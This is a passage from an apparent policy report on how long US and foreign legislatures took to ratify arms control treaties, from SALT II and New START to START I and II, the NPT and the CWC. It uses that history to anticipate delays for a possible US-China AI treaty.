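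Supporters had good reason to hurry because START I had expired in December 2009, ending the American right to inspect Russian nuclear forces on site. But the committee's chairman, John Kerry, put off its vote from early August until after the summer recess, hoping to win over more Republicans. The committee approved the treaty on 16 September by 14 to 4. It reported the treaty on 1 October with 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*. The full Senate did not debate the treaty until after the midterm elections in November.

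The main objection to the treaty itself concerned missile defence. In the preamble, the two governments recognised a relationship between offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Article V barred both countries from converting launchers for long-range missiles into launchers for missile defence interceptors. Russia also declared at signature that the treaty would be viable only if American missile defences did not grow enough to threaten the Russian deterrent. Republican critics feared that Moscow would use all this to pressure a future president into limiting missile defences.

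The administration replied that the preamble imposed no obligation and that it had no plans to convert launchers anyway. Russia's declaration was not part of the treaty, and the White House sent it to the Senate for information, not for consent. These were good legal answers, but they did not fully address the political worry that Russia might threaten to withdraw if the United States expanded its defences. Any party can make such a threat, whatever the preamble contains.

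John McCain proposed deleting the disputed sentence from the preamble. The sentence had no operative effect, but deleting it would have changed the agreed text and required Russia's consent, so the amendment threatened the treaty. The Senate rejected it on 18 December by 59 to 37. To reassure senators without changing the treaty, Obama wrote to Senate leaders the same day, promising to go ahead with all four planned phases of missile defence in Europe.

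Republicans, led by Jon Kyl of Arizona, wanted the government to spend more on maintaining warheads and rebuilding the ageing laboratories and factories that produce them, although the treaty regulated neither. Section 1251 of the defence act for 2010 already required a report on plans for the stockpile, the weapons complex and the missiles and bombers, and Obama submitted it with the treaty. He planned to spend about $80 billion on the weapons complex over ten years, and in November he raised the figure to about $85 billion.

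It is hard to tell whether the modernisation funding won votes. Kyl, who had negotiated for the money, said in November that there was not enough time left to deal with the treaty that year, and he voted against it. Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker, the Republican senators from Tennessee, which has a major weapons plant, voted for it. Alexander had stressed the funding when he announced his support. The money probably mattered to a few senators, and the treaty's supporters needed to win over only a few.

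The Senate began debating New START on 15 December, voted for cloture on 21 December and approved the treaty the next day by 71 to 26. The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) shows that Harry Reid, the majority leader, asked for unanimous consent to rule out further amendments and go straight to the vote. With 97 senators voting, the required two-thirds majority was 65 votes.

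The timing probably decided the result. All 58 members of the Democratic caucus voted for the treaty, along with 13 Republicans. After the midterm elections, the caucus was due to fall to 53 in January, and three of the 13 Republicans were leaving the Senate. If every remaining supporter had voted the same way in the new Congress, the treaty would have had 63 votes, and supporters would have needed at least four more Republicans to reach two-thirds of a full Senate. The committee would also have had to report the treaty again before any vote. The start of the new Congress served as a deadline for New START, much as the Moscow summit had for INF, but missing the New START deadline might have ended the treaty.

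Russia waited for the Senate to act on New START, and its parliament finished approving the treaty in late January 2011. The two governments exchanged instruments of ratification in Munich on 5 February, 45 days after the Senate vote. The treaty remained in force for exactly fifteen years.

### SALT II: a treaty without a vote

The usual short explanation for why SALT II never entered into force is the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 18 June 1979, and the Senate received it on 25 June. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter wrote to Byrd, who was majority leader then too, and asked him to delay consideration of the treaty, and the Senate never took it up.

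SALT II was already in trouble before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Foreign Relations Committee, which was more sympathetic to the treaty than most of the Senate, endorsed it on 9 November by only 9 to 6, one vote short of the two-thirds share needed in the full Senate. It reported the treaty with 2 reservations and 18 statements and understandings. On 20 December, the Armed Services Committee voted 10 to 0, with seven members abstaining, to adopt a report that judged the treaty as it stood to be against US security interests.

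Senators doubted SALT II for several reasons. Critics objected that it let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles of a kind the United States did not have, and that it did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber. The United States had lost its listening posts in northern Iran in the Iranian revolution earlier in 1979, so supporters could not easily show that the country would be able to detect cheating in Soviet missile tests. Other senators, including Sam Nunn of Georgia, first wanted a commitment to higher defence spending. Carter announced a larger military budget in December to satisfy them, and Obama struck the same kind of bargain thirty years later.

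Outside events then delayed the treaty. At the end of August, Frank Church, the committee's chairman, revealed that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Church, who faced a difficult re-election, said that the Senate would not approve the treaty until the brigade left. The intelligence agencies later concluded that Soviet troops had been in Cuba since the early 1960s, but the affair had already disrupted the hearings and soured the debate. In November, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, which further damaged Carter's standing.

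No one can know whether SALT II would have passed if the Soviet Union had stayed out of Afghanistan. Carter would have needed nearly all the Democrats, several of whom opposed the treaty or were undecided, and at least nine Republicans, so he might well have lost even without the invasion. This matters for forecasting because an invasion looks like bad luck that could happen to any treaty, but the bare committee majority less than five months after signature was a visible warning that this one might fail.

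During a six-month wait in the Senate, a treaty can also lose votes because of unrelated quarrels with the other party, and a treaty with few votes to spare cannot survive many such quarrels. SALT I was in force 130 days after signature. At that speed, SALT II would have been in force by the end of October 1979, before the hostage crisis and the invasion.

### Keeping to SALT II without ratifying it

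Both governments nevertheless kept to most of SALT II's limits for several years. Carter said that the United States would observe the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it, but on 30 May 1982 he said that the United States would not undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. According to the Congressional Research Service study, Congress had some influence over this policy, since many members had urged Reagan to respect the limits. In 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the country over one of the limits.

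The arrangement ended in 1986. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations, including developing a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed only one. In May he announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the SALT limits, and in late November the Air Force deployed one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed. By then the treaty would already have expired, at the end of 1985.

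The two sides treated SALT II as a freeze and never carried out its reductions. At signature, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and the treaty would have required it to cut that number to 2,250. Each government kept to the limits that were easy to keep, and neither expected the other to destroy weapons under a treaty that was not in force.

Informal observance probably lasted as long as it did because complying required little of either side. The Congressional Research Service notes in its treaty catalogue that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to significantly change its planned nuclear forces. The limits were also easy to check, because satellites could count missile silos and submarines. The United States also kept its underground tests within the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit during the sixteen years before that treaty entered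 into force.

A government could use the same method to cover the wait for an AI treaty, but it would be harder. Reagan could keep to SALT II by giving orders about the government's own submarines and bombers. Private companies build the most advanced AI systems in the United States, so a president who promised restraint would need either their cooperation or a legal power to restrain them. The other government would also find the promise harder to check, since a training run looks much like other computing from outside a data centre. And a limit on AI development would be hard to keep if companies were planning to exceed it within months.

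### What made the difference

President Nixon won consent to the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 and President Reagan to the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, both from Senates that the opposing party controlled. Carter and Obama each had a Senate majority of about 58 seats, but SALT II never came to a vote under Carter, while New START passed under Obama with six more votes than it needed. Party control of the Senate did not predict the result. Republican presidents seem to have had an advantage, since most Democrats supported arms control anyway and sceptical Republicans were reluctant to defeat a president of their own party. The evidence from Bill Clinton, a Democrat, is mixed, since the Senate approved START II by 87 to 4 and the CWC by 74 to 26 but then rejected the CTBT.

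This pattern comes from a handful of votes during a period when Democrats were consistently more supportive of arms control than Republicans. Nobody knows whether it would apply to an AI treaty, since the parties' positions on AI are less settled.

Senators wanted something in return for supporting each of the four treaties. Jackson got a rule for the next negotiation after SALT I, Byrd got a rule for interpreting treaties with INF, Kyl's colleagues got money for the weapons complex with New START, and Nunn was getting a bigger defence budget during the SALT II debate. None of these demands required the other government to give anything up, and only the settlement of INF's inspection problem needed its agreement. The domestic bargains took weeks or months but did not reopen the treaties. Negotiators of an AI treaty could expect similar demands, such as money for domestic AI or computing capacity,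 and could shorten the wait after signature by settling some of them beforehand.

After SALT II, the Senate tried to reduce such surprises. In 1985 it set up an Arms Control Observer Group, a bipartisan panel whose members met negotiators and attended talks with the Soviet Union. The INF negotiators also kept a core group of senators informed. Neither step prevented the disputes of spring 1988, so early consultation is at best a partial remedy, though it may have widened the final margin.

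The most consistent difference was whether there was a date after which approval would become harder or less valuable. For INF that date was the summit, and for New START it was the start of the new Congress. Nixon's accords moved quickly without a formal deadline, although the coming election gave both parties reason to finish. SALT II had no such date, and bad news slowly accumulated. Its opponents lost nothing by delaying, and Carter had no event he could use to make undecided senators choose.

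### Fewer treaties since 2010

The Senate has not approved a major arms control treaty since New START, mainly because presidents have not submitted one. They have submitted smaller agreements, such as protocols to the African and South Pacific nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties in 2011 and the Arms Trade Treaty in 2016, and the Senate has approved none of these.

Presidents were moving away from treaties long before 2010. The Congressional Research Service study traces this mainly to their fear that a minority of senators could block what the president, and even most of the Senate, wanted. In 1972 J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, complained of a "steady attrition" in the importance of the treaties that presidents submitted. The study found that few important political or military commitments since the 1950s were made as treaties, apart from arms control and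 the Panama Canal treaties of 1977.

According to the same study, the Senate has rejected very few treaties. This is partly because presidents tend to hold back agreements they expect the Senate to reject, so the low rate is weak evidence that they worry too much. SALT II, for instance, does not count as a rejection because Carter asked for a delay before the Senate voted.

Some presidents also preferred to avoid treaties for reasons unrelated to votes. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and eliminate large numbers of short-range nuclear weapons, without consulting or informing the Senate first, and Gorbachev reciprocated within about a week. George W. Bush doubted that formal treaties served American security, and he put his planned nuclear reductions into the Moscow Treaty only because Russia insisted. The first Trump administration argued that arms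 control restricted the United States too much and other countries too little.

Senators have resisted attempts to bypass them, sometimes effectively. In 1997 the Clinton administration did not intend to submit an agreement that adjusted the limits on Russian troops under a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Senate leaders linked the matter to their approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Clinton submitted the agreement. The Senate approved it unanimously five weeks later. If an administration tried to keep an AI agreement from the Senate, senators could likewise hold up something else it wanted.

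Since 2010, negotiations have failed before reaching the Senate. The United States and Russia last held formal strategic stability talks in January 2022, and China declined a second meeting on arms control after the first in November 2023. When New START expired in February 2026, President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's proposal that both countries keep to its central limits for another year. Trump instead wanted a "new era of arms control" with China included in the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026).

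## Waiting for the other side to ratify: START I and START II

The US Senate approved START I fourteen months after signature and START II three years after signature. In both cases, more time passed after the vote than before it, because the treaties also needed approval from Russia and, for START I, from three countries that were not yet independent when it was signed.

### How START I came to have five parties

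George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991, assuming that one Soviet government would control all the Soviet weapons it covered. When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, about 3,400 of its long-range warheads were outside Russia, with roughly 1,900 in Ukraine, 1,410 in Kazakhstan and 100 in Belarus, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. Russia kept the launch codes but could no longer order anyone to destroy missile silos in those countries.

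On 23 May 1992 the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus signed the Lisbon Protocol, an addition to START I under which the four successor states together took over the Soviet Union's obligations. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". Under Article VI of the protocol, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Lisbon Protocol* (1992), each of the four would exchange instruments of ratification with the United States. START I would enter into force on the day of the final exchange, so a delay by any of the five governments could hold up the treaty.

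The five governments ratified in this order:

| State | Approval of START I | Joined the NPT without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2 July 1992 | 14 February 1994 |
| United States | 1 October 1992 | Not required |
| Russia | 4 November 1992, by 157 to 1, with a condition on exchanging instruments | Not required |
| Belarus | 4 February 1993, by 218 to 1 | 22 July 1993 |
| Ukraine | 18 November 1993, by 254 to 9, with 13 conditions; 3 February 1994, by 260 to 3, without them | 5 December 1994 |

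The vote counts come from Skootsky (1995), *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*, compiled at the Monterey Institute. The Federation of American Scientists (1995) gives the same dates and reports that Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until the other three had met all their Lisbon commitments, including joining the NPT.

The Russian parliament made NPT membership a requirement for START I to enter into force, which the Lisbon Protocol had not done. The treaty had needed two ratifications when Bush and Gorbachev signed it, and now needed five, plus three NPT accessions.

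Washington and Moscow had both approved START I by 4 November 1992, 462 days after signature. It took another 761 days to enter into force, more than 60 percent of the total wait. For 364 of those days, from February 1993 to February 1994, Ukraine was the only one of the five parties that had not approved the treaty without conditions. All five parliaments had approved it by the final 305 days, when Russia was waiting for Ukraine to join the NPT.

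### What Russia and Ukraine wanted

President Boris Yeltsin said in September 1993 that Russia could not allow Ukraine to be a nuclear power. Without the NPT condition, Russia might have had to make its START I cuts while neighbouring Ukraine, having ratified the same treaty, still claimed to own nuclear weapons. The condition also gave the United States another reason to press Ukraine, since START II could not enter into force before START I did. American officials wanted Ukraine to give up the weapons anyway, so it is hard to say how much pressure this added.

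Ukraine had declared in 1990 that it would not keep nuclear weapons. By May 1992 it had sent all its short-range warheads to Russia, and many members of its parliament, the Rada, came to think that it had received nothing in return. Serhiy Holovaty, who sat on the Rada's foreign affairs commission, had warned that January, "We don't want to be the fool." Ukraine could not launch the remaining long-range missiles, but it used them to bargain for security guarantees against Russia, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, and money to dismantle the missiles.

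The sides were far apart on all three. In January 1993, American sources said that Ukraine had turned down the guarantees on offer because it also wanted Russia to promise not to use economic coercion or cut off Ukraine's energy. In October, the Ukrainian foreign minister put the cost of dismantling the weapons at $2.8 billion, while the United States was offering $175 million.

Yeltsin and the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, seemed to have solved the problem on 3 September 1993 at Massandra, in Crimea, where they agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel. Russia annulled the agreement eighteen days later. It accused Ukraine of adding, after the signing, a handwritten amendment that excluded 46 of Ukraine's newest missiles. Ukraine said the amendment had been there when the presidents signed.

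In November the Rada ratified START I but rejected the commitment to join the NPT. It also declared that Ukraine had to destroy only 36 percent of its missiles and bombers and 42 percent of its warheads. START I cut the Soviet arsenal by about the same proportions, so the Rada was treating Ukraine as an ordinary party that owed its share of the reduction. Russia and the United States needed Ukraine to give up all of these weapons. The dispute arose because START I set its numbers for one Soviet arsenal and did not itself divide the cuts among four countries.

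Russia rejected the conditional ratification within days. Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed a Trilateral Statement on 14 January 1994, 57 days after the Rada's vote. Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, and Russia would supply 100 tons of reactor fuel over the same period, with $60 million from the United States. Ukraine would receive security assurances once it joined the NPT. Ukrainian officials described the statement as a declaration, not a treaty, so the Rada did not have to ratify it. Some deputies objected furiously, and one called for Kravchuk's impeachment, but on 3 February the Rada dropped its 13 conditions.

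Ukraine still would not join the NPT. A vote to do so on the same day fell about 24 short, and the exchange of warheads for fuel soon ran into trouble. Ukraine suspended its warhead shipments in March, accusing Russia of releasing secret details of one. Later that month it said it was reconsidering the timetable because the reactor fuel had not arrived. In April it announced that the first fuel rods had come and that it planned to send another 60 warheads. By September, Ukrainian leaders were complaining that they had received only about $10 million of the $350 million in disarmament aid the United States had promised.

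Ukraine also elected a new parliament and president in 1994. As a candidate in June, Leonid Kuchma said that Ukraine should not join the NPT for the time being. He won the presidency in July, promised in August to persuade the Rada to join, and submitted the treaty in October. The Rada approved it on 16 November by 301 to 8, but again with conditions. It required a signed international document guaranteeing Ukraine's security, according to *NPT and East Europe* (1994), a report by the anti-nuclear information service WISE.

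Ukraine would not join the NPT without signed security assurances, the nuclear powers would not give the assurances until Ukraine joined, and Russia would not bring START I into force until both had happened. The leaders solved this by taking all three steps at a summit in Budapest on 5 December 1994. Ukraine handed over its instrument of accession to the NPT, the United States, Russia and Britain signed a memorandum of security assurances with Ukraine, and the five START I parties exchanged their instruments of ratification. The memorandum included a promise to refrain from economic coercion, which Ukraine had sought almost two years earlier.

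The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders but did not commit to defending it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A state thinking of giving up an important capability in return for similar assurances would now probably ask for more, so such a bargain could take longer to reach.

### What happened to the weapons during the wait

The three-year wait did less harm than one might expect, because the governments carried out much of START I before it entered into force. In September 1991 Bush took US bombers off alert, along with the missiles that START I would eliminate. By September 1994 Russia had deactivated 326 of its older SS-11 missiles, and Belarus had returned 45 of its 81 mobile missiles. By the time the Rada approved the NPT, Ukraine had sent about 400 warheads to Russia and deactivated all 46 missiles over which the Massandra agreement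 had collapsed. Most of these steps served the governments' own interests, since the weapons were old or expensive to maintain.

One dispute during the wait was over missile test data. The Soviet Union had promised not to encrypt the data that its missiles transmitted in test flights after 29 November 1991. Russia encrypted the data from a test flight that December, admitted that this departed from the commitment, and gave the United States technical data from the flight. The American government considered the matter closed. Negotiators of an AI treaty could similarly arrange for some information to be exchanged before entry into force, although this would help only if both governments answered questions as readily as Russia did.

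### START II and the Duma's objections

Bush and Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993, expecting it to enter into force that year. But it could not do so until START I did, 701 days after the signing. Yeltsin sent START II to the Russian parliament in February 1993, but dissolved the parliament that autumn during a violent struggle for power. He submitted the treaty to the new lower house, the State Duma, in 1995, and the US Senate approved it in January 1996.

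The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* details Russian critics' substantial arguments against the treaty. START II banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, which were the core of the Russian force, but allowed them on submarines, where the United States kept most of its warheads.

The rules for removing warheads also favoured the United States. A party could meet the limits by taking up to four warheads off a missile instead of destroying it. Most American land-based missiles with multiple warheads carried three, so the United States could remove two and keep the missile. Most Russian ones carried ten and would still have six after removing four, so Russia would have to destroy them. The treaty made an exception for 105 Russian missiles with six warheads each, but these were a small part of the force.

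Cost was a further problem. As older missiles wore out, Russia's arsenal could fall to around 1,500 warheads, well below the treaty's limit of 3,500. To keep up with the United States, Russia would have had to build several hundred new single-warhead missiles that it could not afford. Many deputies therefore refused to support START II until the government presented a plan to finance its nuclear forces to 2010. Yeltsin's ministers argued that the same facts favored ratification, because Russia's forces would shrink in any case and only START II would make the United States reduce its own.

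Other objections had little to do with the treaty's terms. In April 1998 Yeltsin forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, and many deputies retaliated by ignoring his other priorities. That June, fewer than 50 of the Duma's 450 members attended a meeting on START II with the defence and foreign ministers. Deputies also objected to American plans for missile defence and to NATO's expansion into central and eastern Europe.

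American military action twice delayed a Duma vote on START II that had seemed close. The Duma put the treaty off in December 1998 after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and it cancelled a debate scheduled for 2 April 1999 when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, a paper from a Vienna research centre, argues that governments can hardly ever isolate arms control from the wider relationship. In his account, SALT I only looks like an exception. It was concluded during the Vietnam War because Nixon deliberately limited the war's effect on relations with the Soviet Union. START II had no such protection in the Duma, where opponents could use each crisis to put off a vote.

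The Duma voted quickly once Russian politics changed. Elections in December 1999 weakened the Communists, who had led the opposition, and Yeltsin resigned on the last day of the year. Vladimir Putin made START II a priority after winning the presidency in late March 2000, and the Duma approved it on 14 April by 288 to 131. The upper house approved it five days later by 122 to 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000).

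### Why Russian approval did not bring START II into force

By 2000 the agreement included a protocol that had not existed when the Senate approved START II in 1996. The treaty required both countries to finish their reductions by 1 January 2003, almost ten years after signature. By 1997 less than six years remained, with no ratification in sight. Clinton and Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki that March to move the deadline to the end of 2007, and their governments signed the protocol on 26 September. The extension would save Russia money, since many of the weapons would reach the end of their service lives by then anyway. Because the protocol changed the treaty, the Senate had to consent again.

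START I had avoided this problem. Its cuts were due within seven years of entry into force, so a three-year delay moved the whole schedule back without an amendment. START II set a fixed date, and the delay used up time the parties needed to comply. An AI treaty with fixed dates for reductions or inspections would carry the same risk, and a fixed computing limit could become outdated before the treaty entered into force.

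On the same day in September 1997, the two governments signed agreements on the ABM Treaty, including one that distinguished permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from the long-range defences that the treaty restricted. The Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* describes the main conditions that the Duma set in Russia's ratification law. Under Article 9, START II could not enter into force until the United States had ratified both the protocol and the ABM agreements. Article 2 gave Russia the right to withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

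Clinton had decided not to send the protocol to the Senate until Russia approved START II. When Russia did, its ratification law made the next step depend on the Senate, where support for the ABM Treaty was weak. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000), analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the Senate was unlikely to approve any agreement that restricted missile defences and that Russia would reject any agreement that satisfied the Senate. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, warned that the Duma's vote might prove "a false dawn".

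The Senate never approved the protocol or the ABM agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that Dmitry Rogozin, who chaired the Duma's foreign affairs committee, said the American withdrawal had freed Russia from the treaty's conditions. Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty three weeks earlier, with lower limits and no ban on multiple-warhead missiles, so by then neither government was trying to save START II.

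Both legislatures contributed to START II's failure. The Duma's delay meant that the Senate had new agreements to approve, and by then the Senate was no longer willing to approve them. If the Duma had approved START II during 1996, neither the protocol nor the 1997 ABM agreements would have existed, and the two presidents could have exchanged instruments of ratification. If the Senate had approved the 1997 agreements in the summer of 2000, the treaty could have entered into force despite the Duma's delay.

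### How one delay leads to another

Both treaties acquired conditions while they waited, but Ukraine's were much easier to meet than the Duma's. Presidents and ministers could supply fuel, money and written assurances on their own authority, or with funds that Congress had already approved. It took them 57 days to agree on the Trilateral Statement. The Duma's condition needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A condition that needs a second legislature's vote starts another ratification process with the same risks, and that legislature may add conditions of its own.

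A longer wait also increases the risk that some event will ruin the bargain. If, for illustration, such an event had a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, a treaty that waited six months would survive about 95 percent of the time, and one that waited seven years about 48 percent. The seven years between START II's signature and the Duma's vote included a new Russian parliament, a new president in each country, two bombing campaigns and the first enlargement of NATO since the Cold War. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly argue that a longer gap between signature and ratification makes it more likely that a change of government will alter the conditions that made signature possible.

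New leaders and legislators can also help. Ukraine joined the NPT under a new president and a new parliament, and the Duma approved START II only after an election and Yeltsin's resignation. A government facing an obstinate legislature may therefore gain by waiting a little longer, but it has to keep the rest of the agreement intact in the meantime. Clinton and Yeltsin did this for START I but could not do it for START II.

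Ratification can also take longer when one side waits for the other to finish before it starts, because the two periods add up. This nearly happened with New START, when the Russian parliament held back until the Senate had voted. With START II, the Senate went first, then the Duma, and then it was the Senate's turn again.

### Which of these delays could arise with China

The United States and China are each very unlikely to break up as the Soviet Union did, but an AI treaty between them could still come to need a party that its negotiators had not expected. If American or Chinese companies moved their largest data centres to a third country after signature, or a developer there caught up with them, one government might refuse to proceed until that country joined. The third country could then ask for compensation, as Ukraine did.

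Linkage to other disputes is much more likely. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it had suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China could similarly withhold its instrument of ratification over Taiwan or American controls on exports of advanced chips. Missile defence could also become an issue again. The Congressional Research Service notes that the missile shield President Trump ordered in January 2025 may affect future arms control talks with both Russia and China.

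If the Senate attached a condition that changed China's obligations, China would have to decide whether to accept it and might ask for something in return. China could also attach its own conditions, and any that needed a Senate vote would be harder to meet. Changes of government matter mostly on the American side, because China's leaders don't face an election like the one the United States holds for president every four years.

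The greatest difference from Russia is that outsiders would see little of China's deliberations. The Duma debated START II in public for years, and its objections were specific enough for Clinton to respond with a later deadline and an offer of deeper cuts, to force levels Russia could afford. If the Chinese military objected to inspections of data centres, American officials might learn only that Beijing was still studying the treaty, and would not know whether to offer a concession or to whom. But once China's leaders had decided, the Standing Committee could probably act within days or weeks, as the Soviet Presidium did with INF.

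### How China has handled ratification so far

China has never signed a two-party treaty limiting its nuclear forces, so there is no direct precedent. It has ratified several multi-party agreements at very different speeds.

China was fairly quick to ratify protocols to treaties that make whole regions free of nuclear weapons. In these protocols, nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the countries in the region. China took roughly ten months to ratify the one for Latin America, and between fifteen and twenty months for those covering the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. The United States signed the South Pacific and African protocols in 1996 and has still not ratified them. But these promises required little of China, because it had pledged since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first.

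China was slower when a treaty restricted its own weapons or opened its industry to inspectors. It signed the CWC on the day it opened in January 1993 and deposited its ratification on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the convention entered into force. China also signed the CTBT on its opening day in 1996, but had not ratified it when the Congressional Research Service updated its catalogue in September 2025. Chinese officials have long said the legislature is reviewing the treaty. Many outside analysts suspect China is waiting for the United States to ratify first, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

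China's record on the CWC and the CTBT is consistent with a policy of not accepting costly limits before the United States does, but two cases are too few to establish one. The CWC's approaching start date gave both China and the United States a reason to act that week, and China may have its own military reasons for keeping the option to test. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute Chinese delays to strategic calculation and bargaining between agencies. That would also fit, but they give no cases to check it against.

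If China waited for the Senate, the Chinese delay would begin only after the American one ended. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on a date to exchange instruments of ratification, as the five START I parties did in Budapest, and by seeking domestic approval at the same time. The Senate would still have to vote before that date, and American officials would have to trust that China was making preparations they could not observe.

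## Waiting for many states to ratify: the NPT, the CWC and the CTBT

START I needed five ratifications, and one reluctant parliament held it up for a year. A treaty meant for the whole world can't wait for every parliament, so its negotiators have to decide in advance whose ratifications will be enough and write that into the entry-into-force clause. These clauses are very different in the NPT, the CWC and the CTBT, which helps explain why the NPT took effect in under two years and the CWC in a little over four, while the CTBT is still not in force after thirty.

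### The NPT: three named governments and any forty others

Article IX of the NPT required the three depositary governments (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and forty other signatory states to ratify the treaty and deposit their instruments before it could enter into force. The text, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sets no waiting period after the last deposit and no earliest date. It did not specifically require China or France to ratify, although both had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and so met the article's definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

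The NPT was able to take effect because its entry-into-force clause did not require China or France to ratify. China called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join, while France said it would not sign but would behave as if it had, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Both joined in 1992. If the clause had named all five nuclear powers and nothing else had changed, the NPT would have entered into force in August 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. China and France might have joined sooner if the treaty had depended on them, but the CTBT's history gives little reason to think so.

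President Johnson sent the NPT to the Senate on 9 July 1968, eight days after signing it, and the Foreign Relations Committee held hearings that month. On the night of 20 August, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The committee still approved the treaty in September, but many senators did not want to vote for an agreement with Moscow so soon after the invasion. Richard Nixon, then the Republican candidate for president, said he supported the treaty but that the Senate should wait. The Senate adjourned without voting. In February 1969 Nixon, now president, asked the Senate to act, and it approved the treaty on 13 March by 83 to 15.

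The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia probably delayed the Senate vote on the NPT by about half a year, since the Senate might well have voted in September or October without it. Eleven years later, the invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's remaining chance of ratification. The NPT was in a much stronger position. Most of its restrictions fell on countries without nuclear weapons, so senators did not have to ask whether it left the Soviet Union ahead. It also had the backing of a new president from the other party and more votes than it needed.

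The NPT entered into force 357 days after the Senate's vote, which had come 255 days after signature. Nixon wanted to ratify at the same time as the Soviet Union, and Moscow was generally thought to be waiting for the signature of West Germany, the country it most wanted to keep from acquiring nuclear weapons. Nixon and the Soviet head of state signed their instruments of ratification on 24 November 1969, and West Germany signed the treaty four days later. The United States and the Soviet Union deposited their instruments on 5 March 1970, and because enough other states had already deposited theirs, the NPT entered into force the same day. The Arms Control Association counts 46 parties on that date, three more than the clause required.

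Those 46 did not include most of the countries that had worried American officials. In February 1963 a secret Defense Department memorandum listed eight countries that would probably be able to produce nuclear weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Only Canada and Sweden had ratified the NPT when it took effect, 612 days after it opened for signature. Italy and West Germany followed in 1975, Japan in 1976 and China in 1992, and India and Israel have never joined. The 612 days therefore don't measure how long the treaty took to bind the countries on that list.

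### The CWC: a number and a date

The CWC was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. It did not require any particular state to ratify, so it could take effect without the United States or Russia, which had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons.

The CWC could have entered into force on 13 January 1995 at the earliest, if the 65th state had deposited its ratification by mid-July 1994. Hungary made that deposit on 31 October 1996. The CWC's lag of 1,567 days therefore consists of two years that the negotiators had planned for and 837 days of slow ratification.

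The American delay lasted for most of that period. The United States signed in January 1993, a week before George H. W. Bush left office, and Clinton sent the convention to the Senate that November. The Foreign Relations Committee did not send it to the full Senate until April 1996. The Senate was due to vote in September, but Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, publicly opposed the convention, and the administration had the vote called off because it expected to lose.

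Hungary's deposit the following month, on 31 October, changed the choice facing senators. Until then, voting no or not voting would have kept things as they were. Now the convention would enter into force on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. The parties would then hold their first conference, elect the council that oversees compliance and begin hiring inspectors from among their own nationals. In time they would also have to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside the convention. American chemical manufacturers supported the convention and did not want to lose those exports.

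Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, still opposed the convention, so the administration agreed to 28 conditions and to a reorganisation of the State Department that Helms had wanted. The majority leader, Trent Lott, announced his support only on the day of the vote, after Clinton had promised in writing to withdraw from the convention if other countries used it to spread chemical weapons technology. Senators then voted to strike five more conditions, one of which would have stopped Clinton from depositing the American ratification until Russia had ratified. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April, and the United States deposited its ratification the next day.

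Other governments hurried too. The 65 ratifications that triggered the clause came in at an average of one every three weeks. In the next 180 days, 22 more states ratified, or one every eight days. Some would have done so anyway, since ratifications may already have been speeding up, but China and the United States both deposited their ratifications in the last week, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

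The date made it harder for undecided senators to keep putting off a decision, but it does not fully explain the vote. A 1985 law already required the United States to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so the convention required the country to give up something it had already decided to give up. Lott could also have let the date pass if he had thought the convention was a bad one.

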